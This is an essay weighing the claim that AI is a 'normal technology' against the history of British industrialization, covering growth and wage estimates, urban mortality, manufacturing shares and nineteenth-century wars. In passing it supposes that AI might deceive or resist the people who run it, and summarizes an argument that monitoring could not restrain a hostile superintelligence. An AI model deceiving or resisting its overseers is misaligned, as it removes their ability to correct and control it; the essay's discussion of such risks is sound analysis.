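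The harm also depended on institutions. One reader of Manheim's post compared AI to oil, which has harmed some poor countries but not Norway, and suggested that modern democracies might cope with AI as Norway coped with its oil. Manheim answered that Norway escaped harm because oil is a far smaller part of its economy. But he agreed that institutions matter, and gave regulation much of the credit for stopping the worst abuses of industrialization. Anyone who argues that upheaval is likely therefore also has to argue that institutions haven't improved enough since the 1840s to prevent it.

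The word "likely" also needs care, because upheaval may be likely if AI is normal and still be less likely than if AI were not. Someone who came to the essay expecting an uncontrollable superintelligence, and who now believes that AI is more like steam power, can reasonably feel some relief, even though conditions in the mills were grim.

Based on this record, I think a technology as large as both sides expect AI to be will probably hurt many people while it spreads.

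 The record gives little idea of how badly, or for how long.

To conclude that catastrophe or loss of control is likely, a critic needs different premises. The industrial record contains no losses of control from which to estimate a rate. If AI might deceive or resist the people who run it, it differs in that respect from every technology of the industrial revolution, and the argument no longer depends on AI being normal. Thompson makes this shift in his essay when he turns to the case that AI may not be normal and points out that cars "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

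Catastrophe can also happen without loss of control, because people can kill each other with machines that work as intended. Industrial warfare provides precedents, but they apply mainly to military AI, which the essay doesn't cover.

Our survival so far is also weaker evidence than it seems that we will come through AI. Paul Ohm, the law professor who reviewed the thesis for Jotwell, writes that we "have seen a lot and survived a lot", and bets that AI will be normal too. But anyone able to write that must have survived, however great the earlier dangers were.

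Alexander objects to this whole way of estimating risk. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen divided opinion about the new coronavirus between "growthers", who projected the curve of infections forward, and "base-raters", who thought very bad scenarios unlikely because most of the world changes slowly most of the time. The base-raters' method has a good record in forecasting, but it failed that time. Alexander sees the same habit in Narayanan and Kapoor when they give less weight to "speculative" risks, meaning those that further research might show to be zero. But Manheim also argues from base rates, using gloomier cases. A critic can use both Alexander's argument and Manheim's, but they do not reinforce each other much, because if the growth of AI's capabilities is what matters, the history of ploughs and mills matters less.

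### Where the reassurance comes from

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that their case never depended on the label "normal". Thompson had accepted their view of jobs but rejected their view of AI's dangers, and they replied later in May 2026 in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They explain that only their view of jobs depends on slow diffusion. Their view of misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared. They write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

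This admission is important because slow diffusion is the part of the thesis best supported by industrial history, yet it offers no protection against someone who wants to cause harm today. To deal with misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience measures such as better screening of synthetic biology orders, stronger computer security in hospitals and power grids, and rewards for people who report software flaws. They do not think the transition will be smooth by default. Their calm depends on a good deal of public work, and they acknowledge that the American federal government is not known for doing such work well.

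They prefer that work to what they call extraordinary intervention. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on predicted harms, restricts people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses the normal process of government. They cite the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and officials later rolled it back. But they also mention that when terrorists took up dynamite, the government expanded the FBI's surveillance powers in response, and the country accepted it. Dynamite was surely a normal technology, so calling a technology normal does not settle how strongly a government should respond to it.

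Alexander disputes that deployment will be slow and that control is workable, the two claims the reassurance seems to rest on. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow adoption includes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases, and software for decisions about individuals that still mostly uses decades-old statistical methods. Alexander answers that they are looking at the most cautious users, and that the most aggressive ones will set the pace. There may still be no good sepsis predictor, but he cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and as a doctor himself he thinks that figure is about right. Hospitals played little part in that adoption. He argues that the adopters who matter most are the AI companies, governments and armed forces, and that the companies face few obstacles to using their own products.

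The two sides are partly measuring different things. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this came to only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. A tool can reach many people and still change little of what an economy produces. Alexander replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since an official could get a tariff policy out of a chatbot in a single session. This is a fair objection about AI's influence on decisions, but hours of use are still relevant to its effect on productivity.

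Alexander illustrates the problem of controlling AI with a joke from computer security. A good password will probably protect you unless your enemy is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, in which case nothing will. He thinks that safeguards such as auditing and monitoring are valuable while AI is close to human level, and might work indefinitely if it never went much further, but that they would not stop a hostile superintelligence. Whether he is right depends on what future systems are like and how well people can supervise them.

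### How readers take the word

Readers who know only the title miss these arguments, and even people who have studied the essay have taken "normal" to mean something milder than Narayanan and Kapoor intended. Zuckerman explains that neither electricity nor the internet required "a thoroughgoing overhaul of our laws, economies and politics". That is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's use of electrification as their model of slow and costly reorganization. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, describes their forecast as a "longer, smoother path to powerful AI". They do expect a longer path, but they have since disclaimed the idea that it will be smoother. Even the joint statement in Asterisk describes the effects they expect as "much more, well, normal", which relies on the everyday meaning of the word.

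Some readers interpret the essay correctly. An article published by O'Reilly describes it as a reaction against claims of superintelligence, and agrees that outside the technology industry, AI will probably spread no faster than other new technologies. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor say, and it implies nothing about how much the change will hurt.

Ohm predicted "constructive misinterpretation", and his own quotation of Narayanan and Kapoor is an example of it. In their passage about the dawn of the industrial revolution, they write that people will be better able to prepare for what comes next once the scenario in their essay, a world of advanced AI under human control, has arrived. Ohm replaces that scenario, in square brackets, with AI models achieving "superintelligence". In his version, they appear to advise waiting until superintelligence exists before preparing for what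 follows, which is a much more relaxed position than the one they took.

Ohm likes the label because it works as a "rhetorical shrink ray" on grandiose claims and puts the burden of proof on those who say that AI will be unlike anything before it. That seems fair for people who predict human extinction, but someone who predicts ruined trades and decades of hardship is not claiming anything unprecedented. If people who expect a break with history bear the burden of proof, so does anyone who expects a technology of this size to spread without much suffering. Ohm would also like Narayanan and Kapoor to say more about how AI strengthens people who already have too much power, which is close to Manheim's explanation of why the large transformations went badly.

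The mildest reading of "normal" comes from people who work on AI. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) contrast "radical societal changes" with the possibility that AGI turns out to be a normal technology. They take "normal" to mean that its effects are "no larger than the internet or smartphones" and arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt "without large disruptions". They also compare AI with mechanical industrialization. They argue that even if the most advanced systems stopped improving, the computing cost of a given piece of AI work would keep falling about fourfold a year. Work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They call the result "Cognitive Industrialization" and expect it to affect jobs, education and politics, as mechanical industrialization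 did.

Narayanan could accept nearly all of that and still call AI normal, since he told Mounk that it might be on the scale of the industrial revolutions. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, uses the same comparison to identify AI that would require more than normal preparation. It defines "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and argues that governments should prepare for the real possibility that it will arrive within ten years.

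These few published readers are nearly all specialists, so they cannot show how legislators or the public understand the word. But specialists who have read the essay should be the least likely to misunderstand it.

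## Economic history: growth, wages and health during industrialization

Manheim treats the industrial revolution as a precedent for AI, as do Narayanan and Kapoor, and all three assume that it transformed the British economy. Over two centuries it clearly did, but the economy as a whole grew slowly during the decades of the famous inventions, roughly 1760 to 1840. Historians still disagree about how much of that growth reached workers.

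### How fast Britain grew

No government measured national income in 1800, so historians have to reconstruct it from other records. Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010), in *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*, estimated gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, for every year of that period. For farming, they multiplied the acreage under each crop by yields from farm accounts and probate inventories, then subtracted the grain used for seed and to feed working animals. For industry, they combined production figures for individual goods, using counts of new book titles for printing. Services left the fewest records, and Broadberry and van Leeuwen assumed that domestic and personal services grew in line with population, which rules out any change in output per head in those services.

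They also had to decide how much weight to give each industry. Walther Hoffmann's 1955 index got this wrong. His data covered only 56 percent of industrial output, and he scaled them up to represent all of it, in effect doubling the weight of cotton and iron, the fastest-growing industries. Crafts and Knick Harley each spotted the mistake. Their joint 1992 estimates became the usual point of comparison, though they cover only a few benchmark years.

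For total output the two sets of estimates are fairly close. All figures are in percent a year.

| Period | Output, Crafts and Harley | Output, Broadberry and van Leeuwen | Population | Output per head, Broadberry and van Leeuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 1760–1780 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| 1780–1801 | 1.38 | 1.54 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| 1801–1830 | 1.90 | 1.69 | 1.43 | 0.25 |
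| 1830–1870 | – | 2.40 | 1.18 | 1.22 |

Small differences in estimates of total output make large differences to growth per head. Subtracting population growth from Crafts and Harley's figure for 1801 to 1830 gives about 0.5 percent a year, nearly double the 0.25 in the last column. Broadberry and van Leeuwen's figure rises to 0.42 when they compare ten-year averages instead of single years. The level of output is uncertain too. Broadberry and van Leeuwen value British output in 1801 at £348 million in the money of the time, 50 percent more than the £232 million in an older estimate by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole. Still, none of these estimates of growth per head is much above half a percent a year before 1830. Crafts's 2021 review of recent research, *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, found a gradual acceleration, with no "take-off".

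Growth of 0.5 percent a year is hard to notice, but over sixty years it raises income by about 35 percent (1.005^60 ≈ 1.35). Growth of 1.5 percent a year for 150 years multiplies income by about nine (1.015^150 ≈ 9.3), which is enough to turn a poor country into a rich one. Neither requires a dramatic change in any single year.

Britain's actual record looks much like this. At the rates in the table, income per head rose by about a quarter between 1760 and 1830, and by about 60 percent over the next forty years. Adding the later growth rates in Crafts's slides *How Does Technological Progress Impact Work?* puts income per head in 2001 at about ten times its 1830 level. People who call industrialization gradual and those who call it radical can therefore both be right, because they have different lengths of time in mind.

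The break with earlier centuries was also less sharp than it once seemed. Fouquet and Broadberry (2015) reject the traditional view that European growth was stagnant before the industrial revolution. In *British Economic Growth and Development*, Broadberry puts British growth per head at 0.13 percent a year from 1086 to 1700 and 0.48 percent from 1700 to 1870. Income takes more than five centuries to double at 0.13 percent, and about 145 years at 0.48 percent. Broadberry does not think even the higher rate was particularly fast, and he attributes Britain's lead over other economies to how rarely its economy shrank. English incomes had grown faster for a time after the Black Death, but only because the plague left fewer people to share the land.

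Some trades changed very suddenly, which these averages do not show. In 1780 it took about 2,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton on Samuel Crompton's mule, an early spinning machine. By 1825 it took 135 hours on an automatic one. Employment in cotton rose from 34,000 in 1761 to 427,000 in 1831. Such an industry can change completely and barely affect the national figures. If it makes up a tenth of the economy and its productivity grows by 5 percent a year, while nothing else improves, overall productivity grows by only 0.5 percent a year.

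The modern industries were indeed a small part of the economy. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, cites occupational data showing that textiles, metals and machine-making still employed only 13.4 percent of workers in 1851. Manheim's statement that over a third of the British population worked in factories in 1840 therefore cannot be right, even allowing for some factories in other trades. The 13.4 percent is a share of workers, not of the whole population, dates from eleven years later, and includes people who did not work in factories. Those three trades made up less than a third of industrial employment, so industry as a whole employed over 40 percent of workers. Manheim may have taken a figure for industry as a figure for factories.

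Even industry's share of the British economy, measured by value, changed so little that it might not reveal the industrial revolution by itself. Broadberry and van Leeuwen estimate that industry produced 37.8 percent of British GDP in 1700 and 36.4 percent in 1841. The quantity of industrial goods had grown more than fivefold by 1830, but the goods had become so much cheaper relative to food and services that their share of GDP hardly changed.

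### Who gained, and when

In 1845 Engels wrote that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. Allen (2009) argues in *Engels’ pause* that this account was insightful in many respects. By his figures, output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. The wage figure comes from Charles Feinstein, who divided the average earnings of manual workers by the cost of living. Between 1840 and 1900 real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 percent compared with 90 percent.

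In Allen's estimates, real wages grew slightly faster than output per worker from 1760 to 1800. From 1800 to 1830, real wages did not grow, while output per worker grew by 0.63 percent a year. This fits Manheim's observation that the harm from industry came after an early period of benefits.

Allen thinks growth itself caused the lag. New machines raised the return on capital and so increased demand for it. In his model, only people with income from property save, so the money for investment has to come from them. Profits therefore had to take a larger share of national income before the country could build the factories, houses and railways that the new methods required. Their share rose from about 20 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 40 percent in the middle of the nineteenth, while labour's share fell from about 60 percent to around half. Once investment had caught up, wages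 rose along with productivity.

Crafts disputes much of this. He first points out that Allen's own method gives a rise of 39 percent in output per worker, not 46. More importantly, he distinguishes two ways of adjusting wages for prices. Dividing wages by the cost of living measures what workers could buy. Dividing them by the average price of everything the economy produced measures what workers cost relative to what they made, which determines labour's share of national income. The two measures diverged because cotton cloth, much of it for export, became far cheaper, while workers spent much of their money on food.

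According to Crafts, output per worker rose by 44 percent between 1770 and 1840. Wages rose by 40 percent relative to the price of output, but by only 27 percent relative to the cost of living. Labour's share of income hardly fell, from 61 percent in 1770 to 59 percent in 1840. Profits rose from 17 percent of income in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, but the share going to landowners' rents fell by almost as much. Crafts describes this as a transfer from the old rich to the new rich. He concludes that economists who want an example of machines taking income away from labour "must look elsewhere".

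Crafts may well be right about shares of national income, but workers' living standards depended on what their wages could buy. In his own table, what the average worker could buy rose by less than 5 percent between 1790 and 1830, a period that covers most of a working life. Allen and Crafts disagree about whether employers took the gains or there were few gains to take. The answer is important for economic theory, but it would not have made a worker in 1830 any better off.

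Other historians find larger gains. Crafts cites estimates that real earnings rose between 1780 and 1840 by 46.5 percent (Gregory Clark) or 35 percent (Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf). Clark's index for labourers, which Crafts reproduces in his slides, was no higher in 1810 than in 1760, then rose by about 40 percent over the next thirty years. Clark therefore also finds a long period without progress, but an earlier one than Allen does. Allen replies that some of Clark's changes to the price index make it worse, and that an index using the best of both versions is much closer to Feinstein's.

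Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, point out that most series start from daily wages, although nobody knows how many days a year the labourers worked. They use payments to workers on annual contracts instead, and conclude that older estimates understate incomes during the industrial revolution. They attribute the beginnings of modern growth to an "industrious revolution". If some of the extra income came from working more days, people's welfare rose by less than their income. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of these series to Feinstein's, even though either would strengthen his case.

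Population growth may explain much of the slow rise in wages. The population grew by about 0.36 percent a year before 1770 and by 1.13 percent a year over the next fifty years. Before industrialization, a larger population usually meant lower wages, because the same land had to support more people. Crafts calculates that under pre-industrial conditions, this growth would have reduced real wages by about 25 percent by 1820. Instead they rose by about 12 percent. *Considering the Counterfactual* (2021) estimates that population could grow by 0.4 percent a year before 1760 without reducing real wages, and by 1.5 percent a year afterwards. On this view, technology prevented a large fall in wages. However, the calculation treats population growth as independent of the economy. If industrial jobs allowed people to marry earlier and have more children, industrialization also caused some of the population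 growth that held wages down.

What to expect from AI depends on which explanation is right. If Allen is right, any technology that needs a lot of new capital could hold wages back for decades, although his mechanism is weaker now because more people contribute to savings than in 1800, for instance through pension funds. If population growth was the main cause, rich countries whose populations are barely growing have less reason to expect the same thing to happen again.

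These wage figures are averages, and individual experiences varied widely. Crafts accepts that mechanization was devastating for some workers, including hand-loom weavers and the farm labourers who lost their winter earnings to threshing machines and rioted in 1830–32. Lower-middle-class families, however, grew from 8.6 percent of all families in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846. Kishtainy explains the change over time with a distinction from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Machines displace people from existing tasks, but new technology also creates tasks that people do better than machines. Displacement dominated in the early industrial revolution, and new tasks became a strong influence only in the second half of the nineteenth century.

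### Deaths and heights in the towns

Wages also leave out health. Crafts notes that workers in industrial towns accepted shorter lives in exchange for higher pay, so part of the apparent rise in living standards was compensation for danger. He cites the historian Robert Woods's figures for England and Wales in the 1860s, when life expectancy at birth was 46.5 years in the countryside and 33 in large towns.

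Between the 1810s and the 1860s, life expectancy rose in every kind of place that Woods distinguishes, by about half a year in large towns, nearly two years in London and about three years in small towns and the countryside. Yet for England and Wales as a whole it rose only from 41.1 to 41.2 years, because so many people moved from healthy places to unhealthy ones. Manchester grew from 75,000 people in 1801 to 351,000 in 1871, and Glasgow from 77,000 to 522,000. Although large towns had become slightly healthier, a family that left a village for Manchester still took on a much greater risk that its children would die.

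Manheim claims that mortality shot up in the middle of the century. These figures show no lasting national rise, but they omit the 1830s and 1840s and could miss a temporary one. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney argued in 1998 that life expectancy in the largest provincial towns fell sharply in those decades. If they are right, Manheim's claim holds for the big industrial towns but is too strong for the country as a whole.

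As a reader told Manheim, cities were deadly long before industry. In the 1750s, life expectancy was about 20 in London and 42 in the countryside. London's had risen to 36 by the 1810s. Manheim credits John Snow's work on cholera in 1854 and the London sewers with later reducing urban deaths, but most of London's improvement over this period came before either. Industrialization moved a much larger part of the population into towns before anyone had made them safe.

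Adult height is further evidence about health, because children who eat badly or are often ill tend to grow up shorter. In *Height, Health and History* (1990), Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory used military records to estimate average heights in Britain, and found that men born in the second quarter of the nineteenth century grew up shorter than those born just before them. This fits the evidence of bad conditions in the towns. But the army took volunteers, and taller, healthier men may have stayed away when civilian jobs paid better, so some of the fall may reflect who enlisted. The heights make it harder to believe that rising wages brought better health, but they are too uncertain to show how much health worsened.

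### Industry as a break in trend

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He found that three modes of growth (hunting, farming and industry) described the data well. Output grew at a steady rate within each mode, and about a hundred times faster in each mode than in the one before. Hanson called this pattern weak, but if it continued, a new mode might appear within a century, and world output might then double in a matter of days.

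Hanson's account gives the industrial revolution objection a different basis. He argues that industry was a break with everything before it, so an economy that behaves as economies always have could still change its growth rate enormously. Electricity and the internet would not count as separate precedents, because both belong to the industrial mode. Hanson also found that the change from farming to industry was smoother than the one from hunting to farming, which is consistent with the slow start in Britain.

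But the data are extremely thin. For most of those two million years no records of output exist, so researchers multiply a rough guess about population by an assumed income close to subsistence. Much of the curve therefore reflects only population. Even for Britain, which had a census, tax records and farm accounts in 1801, estimates of growth per head over the next thirty years differ by a factor of two. Fouquet and Broadberry also present evidence that European growth was not stagnant before industry, which means the farming mode was less uniform than a single exponential suggests.

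With so few reliable points, many curves will fit. A single curve that steepens continuously can pass close to most of the same estimates. If that curve is right, growth in the eighteenth century continued an acceleration that had started long before, without a break. Even if the three modes are real, they give us only two transitions, too few to show that the speed-up is always about a hundredfold. Kishtainy mentions that the economist William Nordhaus took a more direct approach and devised tests of whether an economy is approaching unbounded growth. Nordhaus found that most of the conditions were far from being met, because much of the economy is physical.

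Hanson's curves also measure total output, which rises when the population grows as well as when people get richer. Manheim says that farming brought more people and worse health. A faster mode of growth could be good or terrible for the people in it, so Hanson's pattern is evidence about how fast and how large a change might be, but hardly any evidence about how much harm it would do.

### Electrification and the internet

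Electrification and computing both did less obvious harm than early industrialization, although they raised productivity faster. In Crafts's slides, steam added 0.014 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker between 1760 and 1830, and about 0.3 points from 1830 to 1910. In the United States, electricity added 0.4 points a year between 1899 and 1919, and computers and communications added 1.5 points between 1995 and 2004. Comparing two countries is rough, but the differences are large enough to suggest that the harm did not depend mainly on how much a technology contributed to growth.

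Britain's figures for health, wages and working hours improved much more in the electrical age than in the era of the first factories. Life expectancy rose from 41 in 1870 to 53 in 1913 and 69 in 1950. The average working year fell from 2,755 hours in 1870 to 2,112 in 1950. Between 1913 and 1950 real wages grew by 1.5 percent a year, faster than GDP per head, with no sign of anything like Engels' pause. Electricity did not cause most of these improvements, since sanitation, medicine and politics contributed a great deal, but it may have helped by reducing crowding. Crafts points out that people in the early industrial towns crowded together near the factories because they could not live far from their work or in tall buildings. Electric trams and lifts later made both possible.

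The record for computing is more mixed. Between 1973 and 2001, British GDP per head grew by 1.9 percent a year and real wages by only 1.2 percent. That gap of 0.7 points is slightly larger than the 0.63 that Allen finds between output per worker and wages in the worst part of Engels' pause, though output per head and output per worker are not quite the same. Kishtainy adds that real wages in many leading economies have been flat since the late twentieth century. Technology is only one possible cause, along with trade and weaker unions. In Britain, the unequal division of the gains did much less damage than in Engels' pause because wages still grew. At 1.2 percent a year, they rose by about 40 percent over those 28 years, and life expectancy rose by six years.

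Three transitions are too few to show that societies have learned to handle new technology. Wealth, institutions and the technologies themselves all changed from one transition to the next, so we cannot tell which of these made the later ones milder. Britain and the United States, for example, were already much richer when they electrified, and their towns were healthier, partly because of earlier industrialization. The cases are also not independent, because each took place in an economy that the previous one had shaped.

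In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) considers a wider set of seven past upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and argues that all of them eventually became governable. One was the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between Europe and the Americas after 1492. He writes that evolving states and markets absorbed it. It also killed most of the native population of the Americas. Manheim would count it as a disaster for nearly everyone it first affected there, so adding more cases of this kind would not settle the disagreement.

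These cases show that a technology can enrich a country in the long run yet leave its workers hardly better off for thirty or forty years, but they are too few and too varied to give a probability that AI will do the same. Whether a harm is a useful precedent for AI depends on what caused it. The deaths in Manchester came from crowding people into a town without clean water or proper drains, and AI does not require anyone to move to such a place. Stagnant pay is a more plausible precedent, because Allen's explanation of it requires only a technology that absorbs a great deal of capital, and because long after British towns had sewers, wages fell behind output again in the age of computers.

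## Political and military history: how industrial technology shifted power

Britain's economy grew slowly during its industrial revolution, but by 1900 Britain ruled India, had beaten China in two wars and was dividing Africa with its European rivals. People who make the industrial revolution objection cite this history to show that a "normal" technology can change which states dominate others. Industry clearly contributed a great deal to this shift, but part of it began before there were factories, and the winners of the period's wars did not always have the better weapons.

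### Who made the world's goods

In 1982 the economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's share of the world's manufacturing output since 1750, including goods made by hand. A table in Macmillan's textbook feature *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* lists these shares as percentages, and its figures agree with published accounts of his estimates.

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
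|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| South Asia | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Russia | 5.0 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| France | 4.0 | 4.2 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| Japan | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |

China and South Asia's combined share of world manufacturing fell from 57 percent to 8 percent in 150 years. A change this large did not require dramatic growth anywhere. The United Kingdom's share rose from 1.9 percent in 1750 to 19.9 percent in 1860, which required its manufacturing to grow only about 2.2 percent a year faster than the world's.

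The early figures are very uncertain. Another textbook, Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, prints a related set of Bairoch's estimates and calls the data "far from perfect". The economic historians O'Brien and Deng argue that the accessible sources for China cannot support a series of estimates for GDP, or arguably even for total population. Estimates of how much cloth Chinese households wove in 1750 face the same shortage of records, so the decimal places in the table mean very little. The direction of the change is more certain, because even if China's true share in 1750 was only 20 percent, it had fallen by more than two thirds by 1900.

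A country's share of world manufacturing can also fall just because other countries grow. Bairoch addressed this with an index of manufacturing per head, set at 100 for Britain in 1900. Between 1750 and 1860, Britain rose from 10 to 64, while China fell from 8 to 4 and India from 7 to 3. If these numbers are roughly right, the average person in China and India was making less in 1860 than in 1750, so faster growth in Europe cannot fully explain their falling shares.

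The decline in India started too early for factories to have caused all of it. *India's De-Industrialization Under British Rule* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2004) traces the early losses to the collapse of the Mughal empire, which had kept the peace over most of the subcontinent. War and heavier rents made farming less productive, which raised grain prices. Textile workers already lived close to subsistence, so their money wages had to rise with the price of food, and Indian cloth lost its cost advantage abroad. India supplied about 38 percent of the textiles in the West African trade in the 1730s and 22 percent in the 1780s.

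British factories then did much more damage. From about 1810, their cheap yarn and cloth took over much of India's home market, helping Indian customers but ruining many cloth makers. Other countries protected their manufacturers with tariffs, but India's British rulers kept its markets open. In 1885, Indian tariffs averaged 3 percent, compared with about 30 percent in the United States and Latin America.

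Political power helped to decide where industry grew, as well as being shaped by it. The East India Company won the battle of Plassey in 1757 with muskets, cannon and bribery, and began to take control of Bengal before the spinning jenny was invented. Industrial technology therefore can't explain all of British dominance in Asia, because some of the conquests came before it.

### What won the wars

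Manufacturing output is a poor guide to who won wars. By Bairoch's figures, China still made almost 30 percent of the world's manufactured goods in 1830, and it made about as much as the United Kingdom in 1860. Britain defeated China in 1842 and again in 1860, when British and French troops occupied Beijing. Most of China's output came from homes and workshops, and goods such as cotton cloth and porcelain were of little use against warships.

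Steam mattered in the First Opium War (1839–42) mainly because it let the British navy fight on rivers. China's important cities and internal trade lay along them, and wind and current limited where sailing warships could go. The *Nemesis*, an iron steamer that the East India Company sent out in 1840, was 184 feet long but drew only about six feet of water, so it could attack forts and junks near Canton in places too shallow for larger ships. In 1842 steamers towed the sailing fleet up the Yangtze to Zhenjiang, where the river meets the Grand Canal, which carried grain north to Beijing. Once the British held the crossing and had moved on to Nanjing, the Chinese government agreed to cede Hong Kong, open five ports and pay 21 million silver dollars.

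Most of the British guns, however, were still on wooden sailing ships, and much of the infantry came from India, which Britain could draw on because of earlier conquests. The historian Tonio Andrade attributes China's military weakness partly to its long peace before 1839, during which its armies had little reason to improve. A few steamers made a large difference because they overcame distance from the sea, the one obstacle that had protected a badly prepared state.

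Prussia's wars are better evidence about organization because its enemies also had industrial technology. In 1866 the Prussian general staff used five railway lines to bring nearly 200,000 men to the Austrian frontier in three weeks, while Austria relied on a single line for its main army. The Prussian infantry's breech-loading rifle fired several times as fast as the Austrian muzzle-loader. At Königgrätz on 3 July, Austria and its Saxon allies lost about 44,000 men, half of them as prisoners, while Prussia lost about 9,000.

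Four years later the French had a better rifle than the Prussians, with roughly twice the range, and a good railway network. France had also been ahead of Germany in 1860 on both of Bairoch's measures. But the French sent regiments to the frontier before their reservists and equipment had joined them, so trains delivered men to one place and their supplies to another. The German states assembled their units first, then moved them on a timetable that staff officers had prepared in peacetime. Within about eighteen days they had more than 460,000 men at the frontier, while the French had fewer than 300,000. Germany's steel artillery also outclassed the French guns. Ding and Dafoe (2021) add in *Engines of Power* that an efficient telegraph service helped the Prussian army mobilize quickly.

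Prussia had the better rifle in the first war and the worse one in the second, but won both, which suggests that its staff work mattered more than its rifles. Even the railways mattered less than their reputation implies. They determined how fast the armies could gather but contributed much less after that. The military historian Martin van Creveld showed in *Supplying War* (1977) that once the Prussian armies marched away from the railheads, supplies piled up behind them and the soldiers lived largely off the country.

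At Omdurman in 1898 the technological gap was far wider. Herbert Kitchener's army of about 26,000, two thirds of them Egyptian and Sudanese, faced about 50,000 fighters for the Mahdist state in Sudan. His engineers had laid a railway across the Nubian desert to supply the advance, and gunboats supported him from the Nile. The Mahdists charged across open ground in daylight into fire from artillery, machine guns and magazine rifles. More than 10,000 of them died, while Kitchener lost 48 men. Thirteen years earlier the Mahdists had taken Khartoum from an Egyptian garrison under a British general.

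But two years before Omdurman, Ethiopia had destroyed an Italian army at Adwa. Ethiopia had hardly any modern industry, but its emperor, Menelik II, had spent years importing rifles and artillery, and he brought perhaps 100,000 men against fewer than 20,000. A state without much industry could sometimes buy modern weapons and use them well. When Italy attacked again in 1935, though, it had aircraft, tanks and poison gas, and Ethiopia lacked the industry to match them.

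### Why slow average progress offers little protection

Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly calm about AI because they expect it to spread slowly. For wages or public health, the average speed is probably the right measure, since slower change gives people longer to adjust. But the balance of power between states depends on how far the leaders are ahead of the rest, and that gap can become very wide while average adoption barely changes.

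Suppose two states have economies of equal size. One makes good use of a new technology and grows by 3 percent a year, and the other grows by 0.5 percent. After 40 years the first economy has grown by a factor of 3.26 (1.03^40) and the second by a factor of 1.22 (1.005^40), so the first is about 2.7 times as large. If the first state spends 3 percent of its income on its armed forces, its rival has to spend 8 percent to match it.

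If only one of ten such states grows quickly, their combined output rises by less than 0.9 percent a year, which economists would not call explosive. But the leader's share of the total rises from 10 to 23 percent, and no other single state can match it.

The example's growth rate of 3 percent is faster than Britain's total output grew over any of the long periods before 1870 for which there are estimates. The example also leaves out that weaker states can form alliances. Together, its nine weaker states would still have more than three times the leader's output. Weaker states can also catch up. The United States overtook Britain in manufacturing before 1900, and Germany was not far behind.

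Slow change gives states that fall behind more time to respond, but they have to be able to use it. China had 53 years between its defeat by Britain in 1842 and its defeat by Japan in 1895. Japan began its own industrial and military reforms only after 1868, so the number of years cannot have been the deciding factor. In 1905 Japan also beat Russia, partly with battleships bought from British yards, although Russia manufactured more than three times as many goods by Bairoch's estimates.

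### How electricity changed armed forces

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, then researchers on AI governance at Oxford, wanted to know whether a general-purpose technology affects armies in the way economists say it affects industries. Most studies of military innovation are about particular weapons, such as aircraft carriers or nuclear bombs. Ding and Dafoe instead studied electricity, mainly from the mid-nineteenth century to the end of the First World War.

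Hardly anyone foresaw how electricity would change warfare. Inventors and journalists expected rays that would burn up armies or blow up ammunition stores from a distance. Militaries instead used electricity for searchlights, telegraphs, radio, and circuits that let one officer aim and fire all of a ship's heavy guns together. Most of these were modest improvements on their own, but together they made possible the dreadnought, the battleship that made earlier ones obsolete. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who spent his career promoting electrical equipment, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever", but in the First World War British codebreakers used intercepted German radio messages to track submarines.

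Armed forces took decades to adopt industrial technologies. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888 and the British fleet had wireless sets by 1900, but the navy's worldwide network was still patchy in 1914, and the German air force did not have a full set of radio equipment until 1938. The American navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because captains used to commanding their ships independently did not want orders from shore. The evidence that armies were slow to adopt the electric firing of guns is weaker. Ding and Dafoe cite the minigun, an electrically driven machine gun of the Vietnam War, which is poor evidence of when armies as a whole electrified.

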